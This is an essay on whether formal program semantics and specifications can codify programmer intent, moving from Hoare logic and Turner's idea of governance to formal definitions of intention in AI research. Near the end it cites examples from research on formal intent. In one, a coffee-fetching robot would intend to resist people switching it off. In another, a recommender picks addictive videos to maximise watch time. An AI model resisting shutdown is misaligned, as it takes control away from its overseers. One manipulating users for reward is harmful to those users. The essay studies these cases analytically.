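In *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), Floyd draws programs as flowcharts and attaches to each arrow a statement that is supposed to be true whenever the program passes along that arrow. Each type of command has a rule for what we must prove to show that if the statement on the way in is true, the statement on the way out will be too. Floyd proposed that such rules could define the meaning of a language independently of any machine that runs it.

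Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, adapts the method to the text of a program. He writes P {Q} R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. P is the precondition and R is the postcondition, and the whole formula is now known as a Hoare triple. One triple for our example is:

x = 48 and y = 18 {the loop} y is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18

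We can prove this without running the loop. By Hoare's rule for assignment, anything we want to be true of x after "x := E" has to be true of E beforehand, so we work backwards. Suppose we want the greatest common divisor of x and y to be 6 at the end of a pass. The last instruction is "y := r", so before it, the greatest common divisor of x and r has to be 6. The instruction before that is "x := y", so before it, the greatest common divisor of y and r has to be 6. The instruction before that is "r := x mod y", so before it, the greatest common divisor of y and x mod y has to be 6.

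It does hold if the greatest common divisor of x and y was 6 when the pass began. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides the remainder, 12, because 12 is 48 minus two 18s. And any number that divides both 18 and 12 also divides 48. The same reasoning works for any pair, so a pass never changes the greatest common divisor.

Hoare's rule for loops is that if every pass preserves a statement, the statement will still be true when the loop stops. The loop stops only when y divides x exactly, and then the greatest common divisor of x and y is y itself, so y is 6.

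This proves that the answer is right if the program finishes, but not that the program does finish. Hoare's main example divides one number by another through repeated subtraction. To divide 48 by 18, it subtracts 18 twice and is left with 12, but to divide 48 by 0, it subtracts 0 forever. Hoare's triple for the program is still true then, since there is never a result that could be wrong. Floyd's method for proving that a program finishes is to find a quantity that gets smaller at every step but can't get smaller forever. In our loop, y is such a quantity. It goes from 18 to 12 to 6, since each new value is a remainder, and a remainder is always smaller than the number we divided by.

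If the different accounts of a language disagree, someone has to decide which one defines it. Hoare suggests letting the axioms define what the language means, while Turner gives that role to the operational rules. The choice makes no difference to Euclid's program, for which all three accounts give 6.

### The case for the claim

No author discussed here explicitly argues that a formal semantics codifies intent exactly enough that nobody has to ask the programmer. But they provide most of what that argument needs, and this section reconstructs it. Christopher Strachey came close to a slogan for it in a passage Turner quotes, which describes the semantics of a language as "what we want to say" and the syntax as how to say it.

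The argument begins with the fact that public rules settle what a program means. Suppose someone leaves a friend the note "If the baker is open buy bread, otherwise buy crackers and call me." The friend may have to ask whether to call if the baker is open. Scott and Strachey discuss the same ambiguity in commands and observe that people manage because they give each other the benefit of the doubt. In a programming language, parentheses can remove the ambiguity, so nobody has to guess what the author meant.

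The rules also apply whatever the programmer was thinking. Suppose a programmer tries to write Euclid's algorithm but swaps the last two instructions in the loop, so that "y := r" comes before "x := y". Starting from 48 and 18, the machine puts 12 in r, then in y, then in x. Since 12 divided by 12 leaves no remainder, the loop stops and the program prints 12 instead of 6, the greatest common divisor. The programmer meant the other order, but a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a particular machine, has to translate what she wrote. If it produced code that printed 6, the compiler would be faulty.

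Programming-language semantics is stricter than the objective theory of contract. Zehmer could have escaped the sale if Lucy had known he was joking, but a programmer whose mistake is obvious gets no similar exception. The semantic rules also avoid the circularity in the account of assigned intent in law, because the rule for a while loop doesn't mention what anyone would think the programmer intended.

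But this example can be used against the claim. The programmer intended to compute the greatest common divisor, and her program doesn't. If the meaning of her program were her intent, she couldn't have made a mistake. A defender of the claim therefore has to find her intent outside the program, and the obvious place is the postcondition.

Hoare's paper supports this move. He writes that what matters most about a program is whether it "accomplishes the intentions of its user", and that we can prove it does if we can describe those intentions rigorously as statements about the values of variables. He recommends stating the purpose of a subroutine (a reusable part of a program) the same way. The postcondition "y is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18" doesn't name or describe anybody. The program that uses subtraction also satisfies it, so it leaves the method open, as a statement of an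 end should. Hoare points out that we can always replace one subroutine with another that meets the same standard.

Anyone can then check whether a program achieves the stated end. In *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*, Filliâtre rewrites some of Floyd's examples for Why3, a tool for proving programs correct. One example adds up the first n numbers in a list. Its precondition is that n is at least 0 and the list contains at least n numbers, and its postcondition is that the result is their sum. A reader can follow the proof without knowing what Floyd was thinking. Filliâtre calls one of Floyd's arguments for termination unnecessarily complex, so people can agree on what a program should achieve and still disagree about the best way to prove that it does.

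One can also question whether the programmer's mind could settle the matter at all. Turner draws on Saul Kripke's discussion of "quus", an imaginary operation that gives the same results as "plus" for numbers below a certain size and different results for larger ones. If a woman has never added numbers that large, everything she has done or thought when adding is compatible with her having meant quus. Kripke concludes that nothing in her mental history makes it true that she meant plus. Turner takes the agreed rules of addition to fix what "plus" means. If this is right, we would learn more about exactly what "+" means in a program from the rules than from a perfect record of the programmer's thoughts.

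I think this is the weakest part of the case. A sceptic can ask what makes one way of applying any written rule to new numbers correct, just as Kripke asks about the woman's thoughts. Turner could reply that people agree on how to apply the rules of addition. That reply would still depend on people, though not on any one person's psychology.

### Which results did anyone want?

The postcondition has to come from outside the semantics. When our loop finishes, y is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, but x is also twice y, r equals y, and all three numbers are even. We can prove a Hoare triple for each of these facts, but we can't tell from the semantics alone which of them the programmer cared about.

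The strongest true postcondition, from which all the others follow, does not single out the intended result. Floyd shows how to construct this postcondition for many kinds of command. For our loop it is that x is 12, y is 6 and r is 6, which includes the wanted result and two leftover values. Floyd's own first example adds up a list, using a counter i and a running total S. He proves that i ends as n + 1 and S ends as the sum, and remarks that "presumably" the final value of i is of no interest, while S is the desired result. Nothing in his proof distinguishes the two results in this way. He picks out S because he knows what people want from a program that adds up a list.

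So the claim is much more plausible for a program with a stated postcondition than for a program alone. The person with the aim writes, or at least approves, the postcondition. Others can then use the semantics to check the program against that aim without asking her.

### Simonyi's intentional programming

Charles Simonyi, whose teams at Microsoft developed Word and Excel, tried to put more of the programmer's aim into the program itself. He gave "intention" a technical meaning, a reusable definition that a program can refer to. In *The Death of Computer Languages, The Birth of Intentional Programming*, Simonyi (1995) reported that his system had reached about 1.7 million "intention instances" and that his team was by then using it to continue its own development.

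In *Intentional Programming*, Simonyi (1997) describes a system that stored a program as a tree, with each node pointing to the definition of the intention it was an instance of. The system transformed these nodes step by step into more basic ones until it could generate code for a machine. A programmer could change how the nodes were displayed without affecting what the program did.

For example, the tree might contain a node for "the greatest common divisor of these two numbers". One version of the system could expand it into the loop with remainders, and a later version could use a faster method. According to Simonyi, the programmer's "computational intent" should stay the same through all such changes.

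This is the closest any of these authors comes to treating a program as a record of intent, and it partly answers the difficulty about leftovers. A reader who sees a node labelled "greatest common divisor" knows what the loop is for and wouldn't think the programmer wanted a 12 in x. But the system can only preserve what someone put into it. If our programmer selects "greatest common divisor" when she needs the least common multiple, which is 144 for 48 and 18, the system will preserve the wrong choice through every later improvement. Simonyi also describes the intent as the programmer's own, so he is offering a better way to record intent, not claiming that it exists apart from the people who have it.

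### Intent as a step in refinement

The computer scientist Meng Xu makes a different proposal in the 2022 essay *Intent Solicitation in Programming Languages*. Xu describes programming as the gradual refinement of state machines, which describe the states a system can be in and how it can move between them. The process starts with a rough machine that captures what a business needs and ends with one that includes every detail of the finished program. Xu defines a developer's intent as either a decision about how to refine one machine into the next or an assumption that makes the refinement correct.

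In our example, the first machine might only take two numbers and return their greatest common divisor. Using remainders instead of subtraction is a decision about how to refine it. The programmer may also assume that nobody will enter 0 for y, which would make the program fail because the loop starts by dividing by y. Xu argues that every bug comes from a violated assumption of this second kind.

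We can often write such assumptions down. Hoare gives the example of computers that can't store a number above some maximum. If we add 1 to the maximum, one machine might give no result, another might give the maximum again, and a third might go back to 0. He suggests that a language definition leave this open, and that programmers who rely on one of these behaviors state it as a precondition. A stranger can then see what the program depends on and whether it will work on a different computer.

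Xu thinks languages should capture as many intents as possible, and ranks them by how hard they are to express. Some go without saying, such as that no part of a program should write past the end of the memory set aside for it. Programmers can express others with little effort through the types they give to variables, and still others with more effort in formal specifications. Some intents fit only in comments and design documents, and developers don't even recognize some of their own. Xu concludes that guaranteeing a program free of bugs would mean capturing every assumption, which would require reading minds.

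That is a serious qualification from someone sympathetic to the project. It applies most clearly to large programs, where nobody can list everything the developers took for granted. For a program as small as Euclid's, we can probably state every assumption that matters, which may be why the claim looks so convincing for small programs. Xu's definition also describes an intent as a decision or an assumption, and these are things people make.

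### A program nobody meant

On a keyboard with 50 keys, four random keystrokes will spell "x:=y" about once in six million tries. Suppose a cat types it by walking across the keys. Nobody intended to copy one variable into another, but the result is a grammatical program with a complete semantics. Operationally, it copies the value of y into x. Denotationally, it stands for the function that takes (48, 18) to (18, 18). Axiomatically, we can prove that if y is 18 before it runs, x will be 18 afterwards.

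A defender of the claim can accept this without giving up much. If the wind happened to arrange scraps of newspaper into a readable shopping list, real shopping lists would still record what people intend to buy. Similarly, a program or a postcondition can express someone's intent exactly even if the same text could have come about by accident.

By luck, the cat might type all of Euclid's algorithm and a comment after it saying that y will be the greatest common divisor. The semantic rules would apply to its text just as they apply to a programmer's, and strangers could prove that the program does what the comment describes. But they couldn't tell from the semantics whether anyone had wanted the greatest common divisor or, as Turner would add, whether anyone had adopted the comment as the standard the program must meet.

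## What turns a formula into a specification

If we change the last line of the correct version of Euclid's program from "write y" to "write x", the loop runs as before. From 48 and 18 it still leaves 12 in x and 6 in y, but the program now prints 12 instead of 6.

Most people would call this a mistake, but the semantics doesn't distinguish mistakes from correct behavior. The operational rules give every step of the run, a denotational semantics gives the function the program stands for, and we can prove a Hoare triple with the postcondition that the output is 12. We can describe this program as precisely as the one that prints 6.

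The altered program computes something fairly ordinary. Euclid's method turns 48 and 18 into the sequence 48, 18, 12, 6. Each number after the first two is the remainder from dividing the number two places back by the one just before. "Write y" prints the last number, and "write x" prints the second-to-last. A teacher who wants to show her pupils the method just before it finishes might ask for the second-to-last number, and for her "write y" would be the mistake. For someone who wants the greatest common divisor, "write x" gives the right answer only when the two starting numbers are equal.

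So whether the program contains an error depends on a standard that isn't in its instructions. The obvious remedy is to write that standard down beside the program.

### Governance

Turner argues that writing it down isn't enough. He starts from the usual definition of the greatest common divisor. If z ∣ x means that z divides x, we can write it like this:

Gcd(x, y, z) is true exactly when z ∣ x, z ∣ y, and no w > z has both w ∣ x and w ∣ y

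For 48 and 18, the number 12 fails the second clause because it doesn't divide 18, while 6 passes all three. A program agrees with the definition if Gcd(x, y, z) is true whenever the program takes x and y and outputs z. The program with "write x" therefore disagrees with it.

But when two clocks disagree, we can't tell from the difference which one is wrong. The definition doesn't mention programs, and a mathematician can prove theorems from it without any program in mind. In Turner's view, the definition becomes a specification only when an agent gives it governance over a program, that is, takes it as the standard the program has to meet.

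He supports this by describing someone who uses the same kind of formula differently. She finds a program scribbled on paper, doesn't know the language, and wonders what the program does. Suppose it is the version with "write x". She gets it running, and it prints 12 for 12 and 4, and 20 for 20 and 5. She guesses that it computes the least common multiple, the smallest number that both inputs divide. Then she tries 48 and 18, whose least common multiple is 144, and the program prints 12, so she drops her guess. It would be silly to "correct" the program, since she was only trying to find out what it did.

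Now suppose a customer has ordered a program for least common multiples and a programmer delivers the same text. The definition and the test results are the same, but this time the programmer has to change the program. The definition, which was a theory in the first case, is now a specification.

The same difference appears with physical objects. Turner imagines finding stones in a field that change colour with the temperature. At one temperature, red stones turn blue and green stones turn yellow, while blue and yellow stones stay as they are. If the four colours stand for the four possible states of a two-cell memory, this change matches the instruction to put a 1 in the second cell. Other temperatures match the other instructions. If the finder proposes that the stones are a memory and one of them turns the wrong colour, her theory is wrong. But if she has started to use them as a memory,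 the stone is faulty, even though nothing about the stones had to change when she began using them.

People who accept all the same mathematics can also disagree about which parts of it govern the others. Turner's example is the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that Alonzo Church introduced in the 1930s. Some logicians take its rules of calculation to define it, so a mathematical model that breaks them isn't a model of the calculus. Dana Scott invented an important family of models for the calculus and, on Turner's reading, seems to have treated them as governing the rules. On that view, rules that had no model would have to change. Another theorem seems unlikely to settle this disagreement.

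Sometimes one text plays both roles in turn. When developers interview a client, the first description they write is a theory of what she wants, and they revise it if she objects. Once they and the client agree on a version, a program that departs from it is faulty, even though the wording of the description may not have changed. Turner borrows a phrase from Wittgenstein for this change and calls the description "hardened into a rule".

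### Two shopping lists

In Anscombe's comparison, the shopper's list and the detective's differ in the same way. The shopper's list governs what goes into the basket, while the detective's only describes it. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Turner often puts the difference in terms of whether people revise the formula or the thing it is about, but a better test is which of the two counts as mistaken. People revise specifications too. A shopper may cross eggs off his own list because they cost too much, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that developers may have to give up a specification because the client changes her mind, the device would cost too much, or the definition turns out to be logically absurd. The shopper who decides against eggs changes his list without having found that it was a bad record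 of his basket.

His list can be mistaken in another way, though. If he wrote "eggs" when he needed milk, he can buy everything on the list and still come home with the wrong things. A specification can be wrong in the same way, and we can't discover the mistake from the program, because it does exactly what the specification requires.

### Specifications that miss the purpose

Suppose a librarian asks for a program to sort lists of titles, and the programmer adopts the specification "the output is in order", meaning that no title may directly follow one that belongs after it alphabetically. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no titles to be out of order.

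Adding "and contains the same items" rules that program out. But a program that turns *Emma*, *Emma*, *Dracula* into *Dracula*, *Emma* has arguably kept the same items, even though it dropped one copy of *Emma*. To exclude it, we can require that every title occur as often in the output as in the input.

The programmer saw that the first version needed repair by comparing the empty list with what the librarian had asked for. That version was clear and consistent, and programs could meet it. It would even have been a good specification for someone who needed ordered lists to test other software and didn't care what was in them.

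An automatic check might have revealed the problem by warning us whenever a program that ignores its input would meet the specification. But people sometimes want such a program, for example to clear a list, and the warning wouldn't tell us what to add to the specification.

*Insertion Sort*, a chapter from a textbook on proving programs correct, tells students that they can't prove they have the right specification, because it is "an informal requirement in your mind". It suggests that they build confidence by stating the specification in two different ways and proving the two equivalent. This catches mistakes in either formula but not omissions that both share. For example, one version might require that each title be in order with the next one, and another that each be in order with every later title. These are equivalent, but the empty list satisfies both.

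Turner's own condition for programs that compute the greatest common divisor has a similar gap. A program that never finishes would meet it, just as it would satisfy a Hoare triple. We can close the gap by requiring the program to finish, but we know to do this because we assume that anyone who asks for a greatest common divisor wants the program to produce one.

### Smith on the limits of correctness

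The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith thought that such gaps made "correctness" the wrong word for what program proofs establish. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), he describes a program that must take a number C and find two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that it meets this specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it answers 1 and 14. If the programmer then adds that neither A nor B may be 1, the next version might answer −1 and −14.

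He could also require positive numbers, but then no program could meet the specification for 13, whose only positive factors are 1 and itself. Somebody has to decide what the program should do with such numbers, and that decision can't be deduced from the formula.

Smith concludes that a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible, and that computer scientists should call it a proof of "relative consistency". He writes that when a proof fails, we have no more reason to trust the specification than the program, and that in practice people almost always adjust both.

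Smith is talking about evidence, so this doesn't conflict with Turner, who gives the specification authority over the program. A customer can make a specification binding on her supplier and still have good reason to suspect that it contains an error.

Smith's second complaint is that both the program and the specification rely on a simplified model of the world. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. In fact the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Smith argues that a formal specification and a proof would probably not have prevented this, because the designers hadn't thought of the moon and would have left it out of the specification too.

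Smith also imagines writing a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer might specify a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a volume of half a cubic metre and at most 200 watts of power. She would still be unhappy with a cold plastic bag of the right size, or with a refrigerator that flings objects out when the door opens. But if she put a running toaster inside and complained about the temperature, she would have no case against the supplier. Smith thinks it is impossible to write down everything of this kind, and says people rely on common sense to fill in the rest.

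That doesn't show that any particular intent is impossible to codify. Euclid's program is small enough for us to state everything that matters about its output. But Smith's examples show that the written part of a specification for a refrigerator or a missile warning system conveys the intent only to readers who already know roughly what such things are for.

Researchers can now prove much more than they could in 1985, when Smith put the limit at programs of a few hundred lines. They have verified the whole of seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) describes asking one of the people behind seL4 what was left to test. The answer included whether the commands that the kernel offers to other programs are "what was intended". So better methods of proof have not removed the problem with Smith's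 factoring program. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, quoted in a blog post by the historian of computing egdaylight, holds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

Smith asks whose intent counts if a correct program is one that does what someone intended. Turner's case, with one agent and one definition, leaves this question out. Suppose the people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and the weapons designers ask for a system to monitor radar. Several steps later, a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. The program may meet his specification exactly and still be no use to anyone who wants peace. Each person in the chain has adopted a standard for the next, and no formula at the end of the chain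 records all their aims.

### Broken machines

We can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program also runs on a physical machine, and Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that no proof could guarantee what that machine will do.

Paulson replies that this counts only against people who think proofs make testing unnecessary. Physicists prove theorems about mathematical models of planets and use them to make good predictions about real ones. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle answers the claim that verification is impossible by distinguishing the "program", which is a mathematical object, from the "code" that runs on a computer. Turner draws a similar distinction and adds that the definition of the greatest common divisor can govern both. We check the mathematical program against that definition by proof and the running one by experiment, although an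 experiment also tests the compiler, the operating system and the hardware.

These replies seem right, and Fetzer's argument doesn't by itself show that intent escapes codification. It concerns whether a machine will do what a program means, and "write x" would print 12 even on a perfect machine. But it points to a second place where we need a standard. Suppose two computers each print 12 from 48 and 18. One works properly but runs the version with "write x". The other runs the correct program, but a damaged circuit has spoiled the result. We should change the program in the first case and repair the computer in the second. To tell the cases apart, we need the definition of the greatest common divisor as a standard for the program and the semantics of the language as a standard for the computer. So a formal semantics can itself act as a specification, if people use it as one.

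Kripke argued in 1982 that a machine can't supply this second standard for itself. In a passage that Turner quotes, he claims that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on the program its designer intended, and isn't a property of the machine as a physical object. A designer might even want a wire to melt, as in a fuse, while a melted wire in a calculator is usually a fault. We can't tell from the metal alone whether the melting was intended.

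Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, explains the point as one about grammar. "This machine is malfunctioning" is incomplete, though it looks like a description of one thing. We have to add *if we consider it as running a certain program* and, strictly, also specify a way of matching its parts to the program's. We usually overlook this because we know that people built our computers and roughly what for. Kripke asks us to think instead of a machine that fell from the sky. If it shows 12 whenever we enter 48 and 18, it may be a broken device for finding greatest common divisors, or a working one that finds the second-to-last number in Euclid's sequence. Berger (2012) likewise presents Kripke as holding that we know a machine has malfunctioned only if we first assume which function it computes.

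Kripke's argument is convincing about the machine's present physical state, but it is less clear that the missing standard has to be a designer's intent. Millikan would say that a diseased heart is malfunctioning because earlier hearts were copied for pumping blood, and that nobody had to intend this. Burgess disagrees, holding that after Darwin we can say what hearts do but not what they are for. If Millikan is right, a history of selection can supply a standard without any agent. For computers and programs, however, that history nearly always includes people who kept some designs and rejected others based on what they wanted the designs to do.

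Kripke's own argument also makes it difficult to rely on the designer. If nothing in a designer's mental history settles whether she meant "plus" or "quus", we can't settle which function her machine should compute just by pointing to her mind. Burgess observes that we can at least ask a person, unlike a machine, what she is calculating, but we then have to ask what makes it true that she means multiplication by "multiplication". The natural place to look is how other people use the word.

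### Contracts, standards and shared practice

Even if governance requires an agent, it can rest on something public rather than on any individual's psychology. Suppose a company orders a greatest-common-divisor program under a contract that contains Turner's formula, and the manager who signed the contract retires and forgets about it. If the supplier then delivers the version with "write x", it has broken the contract, and a court can establish this by running the program and reading the formula. A published standard can similarly govern programmers' work even after everyone who wrote it has died.

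The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives a version of this idea based on David Pears's commentary on Wittgenstein. On Pears's account, someone who acts intentionally must know what she is doing and when she has succeeded. Taking a definition as a specification then means using it to judge whether a program is correct. If we ask her whether her program works, she compares its output with the definition and justifies her answer by it. Other people can watch her do this and correct her mistakes. The entry contrasts this with the view that a device's function exists only in the minds of its designers and users, which makes it mysterious how the function constrains the device.

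This is a good answer to anyone who thinks governance always needs one particular person's state of mind. It also explains part of what happened with the empty list. Any programmer would have rejected that list without asking the librarian, because programmers know what people normally mean by "sort". Likewise, no one had to interview the designers at Thule to know they hadn't wanted a warning about the moon.

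It doesn't remove agents, though. Pears's account mentions what the person knows, and a contract binds only where people make contracts and courts enforce them. In the legal cases, the rules that assigned an intent to someone also referred to what a reasonable person would have thought. If everybody stopped using a standard, its text would survive, but a program that departed from it would no longer be faulty. Turner gives the example of a man who arranges stones in a pattern that happens to fit an abstract machine. He may be building a computer or making something pretty. The pattern fits the machine either way, and we would ask him why he is arranging the stones to find out which he is doing.

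A defender of the claim about semantics can accept all this and still defend much of the claim. A program and a specification that people have adopted can together record an aim, and strangers can check one against the other without asking anybody. But people have to adopt the specification first, and a contract or a standard shows only what they adopted, which may not be what they wanted.

Suppose a clerk attaches the wrong page to the contract, so that it defines the least common multiple. A program that prints 144 for 48 and 18 now meets the contract, although everyone at both companies wanted 6. The mistake is easy to spot because many people know what the program was for. Following common practice can also produce the wrong program. Imagine that our librarian has *Emma* on her list twice and wants each title to appear once in the result. A programmer who follows common practice will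 keep both copies, and his program will meet the repaired specification. The librarian may have to pay for it, but he can learn that it isn't what she wanted only if he finds out something about her.

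## Mathematical definitions of intent and the mental terms they keep

The librarian wanted each title to appear once, and her programmer could learn this only by finding out something about her. Mathematics might also be able to capture that fact about her. AI researchers have written formulas meant to determine which outcomes any given agent intends. Each formula replaces "intends" with other terms, so whether it removes psychology or only restates it depends on what those terms stand for.

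### Choice with commitment

The standard early attempt is Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), which builds a logic around the roles that Bratman gives to intentions. It represents an agent's beliefs with the set of possible worlds (complete courses of events) that could be the real one, given what the agent believes. The agent believes whatever is true in all of them. A second set contains the worlds the agent has chosen, and the agent's goals are whatever is true in all of those. If the man who wants a squirrel house has the goal of building one, every world in his second set eventually contains a squirrel house.

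People have goals that they drop on a whim, so the logic adds commitment. An agent has a persistent goal if:

1. It has the goal that something will come true, and it believes that this hasn't happened yet.
2. It won't drop the goal until it believes either that the thing has come true or that it never will.

Roughly, an agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done that action. To intend a result, the agent also needs at least the beginnings of a plan, and the result has to come about in a way that fits the agent's goals. This last condition is meant to exclude accidents like the nephew running over his uncle.

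This definition covers intentions that nobody acts on. The man can have a persistent goal of building a squirrel house without ever picking up a hammer. But the second condition is too strict. If he gives up because wood has become expensive, he believes neither that the house exists nor that it is impossible, so the definition implies that he never intended to build it. Cohen and Levesque's full theory therefore lets a goal depend on a further condition, such as the price of wood.

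*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes such conditions part of every intention, which it defines as a "commitment structure" that includes a target and a condition for how long to keep it. An intention can be dormant, can push the agent to act when the situation calls for it, or can be active. The squirrel house might lie dormant until the man has a free Saturday. How strongly an intention pushes the agent to act depends on the agent's memory, its representations of the world and its appraisal of what it should do in the situation.

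These definitions still use mental terms. Cohen and Levesque's logic treats belief and choice as primitives, which means it leaves them undefined. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, notes that other logics also treat intention as a primitive. In Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), intention has the same status as belief and desire and can't be reduced to a combination of them. The logicians therefore disagree, as Sinhababu and Bratman do, over whether intentions are more than beliefs and desires, but both sides describe an agent that has all the usual attitudes.

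The lists of worlds are purely mathematical, but they don't define belief by themselves, because we could write one down for a stone. A list describes what the man believes only if it matches some fact about him. The logic doesn't specify what that fact is, so we have to find it out ourselves.

### Bob's garage

Logics like these are hard to apply to systems that learn from data, because they seldom contain anything labelled as a belief or a goal. More recent definitions use causal models instead. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. He knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, and it does.

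A causal model of this case needs four variables: what Bob decides, what the insurer pays, what happens to the car, and how good the result is for Bob (his utility). Each variable except the decision has a rule for calculating its value from the others. Suppose that the insurer pays 10 if the garage burns and nothing otherwise, that the car burns if the garage does, and that Bob's utility is the payment minus 2 for the effort of starting the fire. His utility is then 8 if he burns the garage and 0 if he doesn't.

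An intervention replaces one of these rules and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, we can set the payment to 10 whatever Bob does. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) bases its definition of intention on such interventions. Roughly, Bob intends to influence the payment if guaranteeing him the payment would make some other action at least as good for him as the one he chose.

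| | Burning, as things are | Not burning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing guaranteed | 8 | 0 |
| Payment guaranteed | 8 | 10 |
| Car's destruction guaranteed | 8 | 0 |

Suppose Bob burns down a garage, which gets him a payment but also destroys a car. He intended to get the payment, because he would have done better to leave the garage alone if the payment were coming anyway. The car's destruction was a side effect, because he would still have preferred to burn the garage if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately from intention, so Bob can still be blamed for destroying the car.

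Now suppose that Bob hates Alice, and that the loss of her car is worth 3 to him. Burning the garage then gives him 11. Not burning it would be worth 10 if the payment were guaranteed, 3 if the car's destruction were guaranteed, and 13 if both were. Only guaranteeing both makes not burning the better choice, so on this test he intends both. If the loss of the car were worth 1 to him, burning would give him 9, and guaranteeing the payment would be enough to make not burning better. He would then welcome the car's destruction but not intend it. If Bob were sure of the payment, he would start a fire just to destroy the car only if that were worth more to him than the effort, which is 2. He therefore intends the car's destruction only when it is worth more than 2 to him.

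The fire, the payment and the burnt-out car are the same in all three versions, which differ only in a number that represents how Bob feels about Alice's loss.

The test considers sets of outcomes because guaranteeing a single outcome may not change the agent's decision. Ward and colleagues describe Alice giving to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so that donating gives her 3. If she got one of the benefits anyway, keeping her money would be worth 2, and she would still donate. If she got any two anyway, keeping her money would be worth 4, and she would not donate. Each benefit belongs to a pair that would change her mind, so she intends all three. The definition counts only sets that would no longer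 change her mind if any outcome were removed, which excludes the mailing list because adding it to a pair makes no difference.

The test also counts the means to a goal as intended. If lightning were about to burn down the garage and the insurer would pay for that too, Bob would have no reason to light a match, so he intends the garage to burn. Ward and colleagues apply the test to a robot that fetches coffee. The robot intends to get the beans and operate the espresso machine, and if people try to switch it off first, it intends to resist them, even if nobody has given it the aim of staying switched on.

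### The sleeping viewer

So far the test identifies only which variables an agent intends to influence. Suppose a robot surgeon operates on a patient who has a small chance of surviving the operation and no chance without it. The robot intends to influence whether the patient lives, but we also want to say that it was aiming at survival, even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore have a second definition. An agent intends to bring about a particular outcome if it intends to influence the variable, the outcome could occur under its policy (its rule for choosing what to do), and no other outcome that could occur would be better for the agent.

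This gives the right answer for the surgeon, but Ward and colleagues show that it can go wrong. Take a program that recommends videos and gets one point for every hour that someone watches. It shows a woman something addictive, and she watches for an hour. With a dull video, she would have switched off at once. Sometimes, though, she falls asleep with the app running, and the program gets eight points whatever it has shown her. (The hours are made up, but the case is theirs.)

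The program intends to influence how long she watches. Under its policy, she may watch for one hour or eight, and eight is the better outcome. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition, the program intends the eight hours, even though it has no influence over them. It doesn't intend the one hour, even though that hour is its reason for choosing the addictive video.

Ward and colleagues repair this by guaranteeing an outcome only in particular settings. A setting fixes everything in the model that is up to chance, such as whether the woman falls asleep. Write π for the policy that an agent follows and π̂ for an alternative. The main condition in their definition is:

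expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with the chosen outcomes fixed, in the chosen settings, as they would be under π

The list of settings, like the list of outcomes, must contain nothing superfluous. If we guarantee the hour of watching in the settings where the woman stays awake, the dull video becomes just as good for the program. Guaranteeing the eight hours in the settings where she sleeps makes no difference, because she would "watch" for eight hours anyway. The list therefore excludes those settings, and the program intends only the hour of watching.

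Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome in this sense, its decision is an actual cause of the outcome in the agent's own model of the world, so an agent can't intend what it believes it can't affect. They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the model contains a chain of causes running from the decision, through the outcome, to the agent's utility. In the first version of Bob's story, the car's destruction doesn't affect his utility, so we can tell without any arithmetic that he didn't intend it. But such a chain doesn't prove intent. There was one when Bob was slightly pleased about the car's destruction, yet he still didn't intend the destruction, which was only a bonus.

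### What the law adds

A lawyer may disagree with the verdict on the car, since Bob knew it would burn. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law instead of philosophy. He wants to determine when a program, such as one that has taught itself to trade, is doing something that is illegal only when done with a certain intent.

He first lists ten conditions that must hold before we can sensibly speak of an agent's intent. Several concern the world. For example, it must have states that actions can change, and there must be some accepted account of causation. Others concern the agent, which must choose its actions, have plans, predict the results of its actions with its own causal model, and prefer some states of the world to others.

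Under his definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have done something else, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims at it. The result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from a great distance, expecting to miss, still intends to hit his target.

The fourth condition contains the word "aims", which is close to what we wanted to define. Ashton offers two ways to satisfy this condition. The agent may desire the result, or there may have been another action that, as far as the agent could tell, was less likely to cause it. He calls the second option implicit aim and defends it as a description of what courts do. If a man of sound mind points a gun he knows to be loaded at someone's head and fires, we don't need a separate inquiry into his aim.

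Implicit aim mentions nothing that the agent wants, but it gives the wrong result for Bob. He could have left the garage alone, and he knew that this was less likely to destroy the car. The car's destruction therefore meets all four conditions, so by this definition Bob directly intended it. Nearly every side effect that someone foresees and could have avoided also meets them. A later version of the definition replaces the clause with a test of whether the agent would have done something else if its action couldn't have produced the result. Bob would not have lit the fire if it couldn't have brought him any money, but he would have lit it if it couldn't have harmed the car. The test gives the right result here because it again depends on what Bob wants, but Alice's case is a problem for it. She would still donate without the tax deduction because the other two benefits outweigh the cost.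 The same holds for each of her other reasons, so testing them separately implies that she has none.

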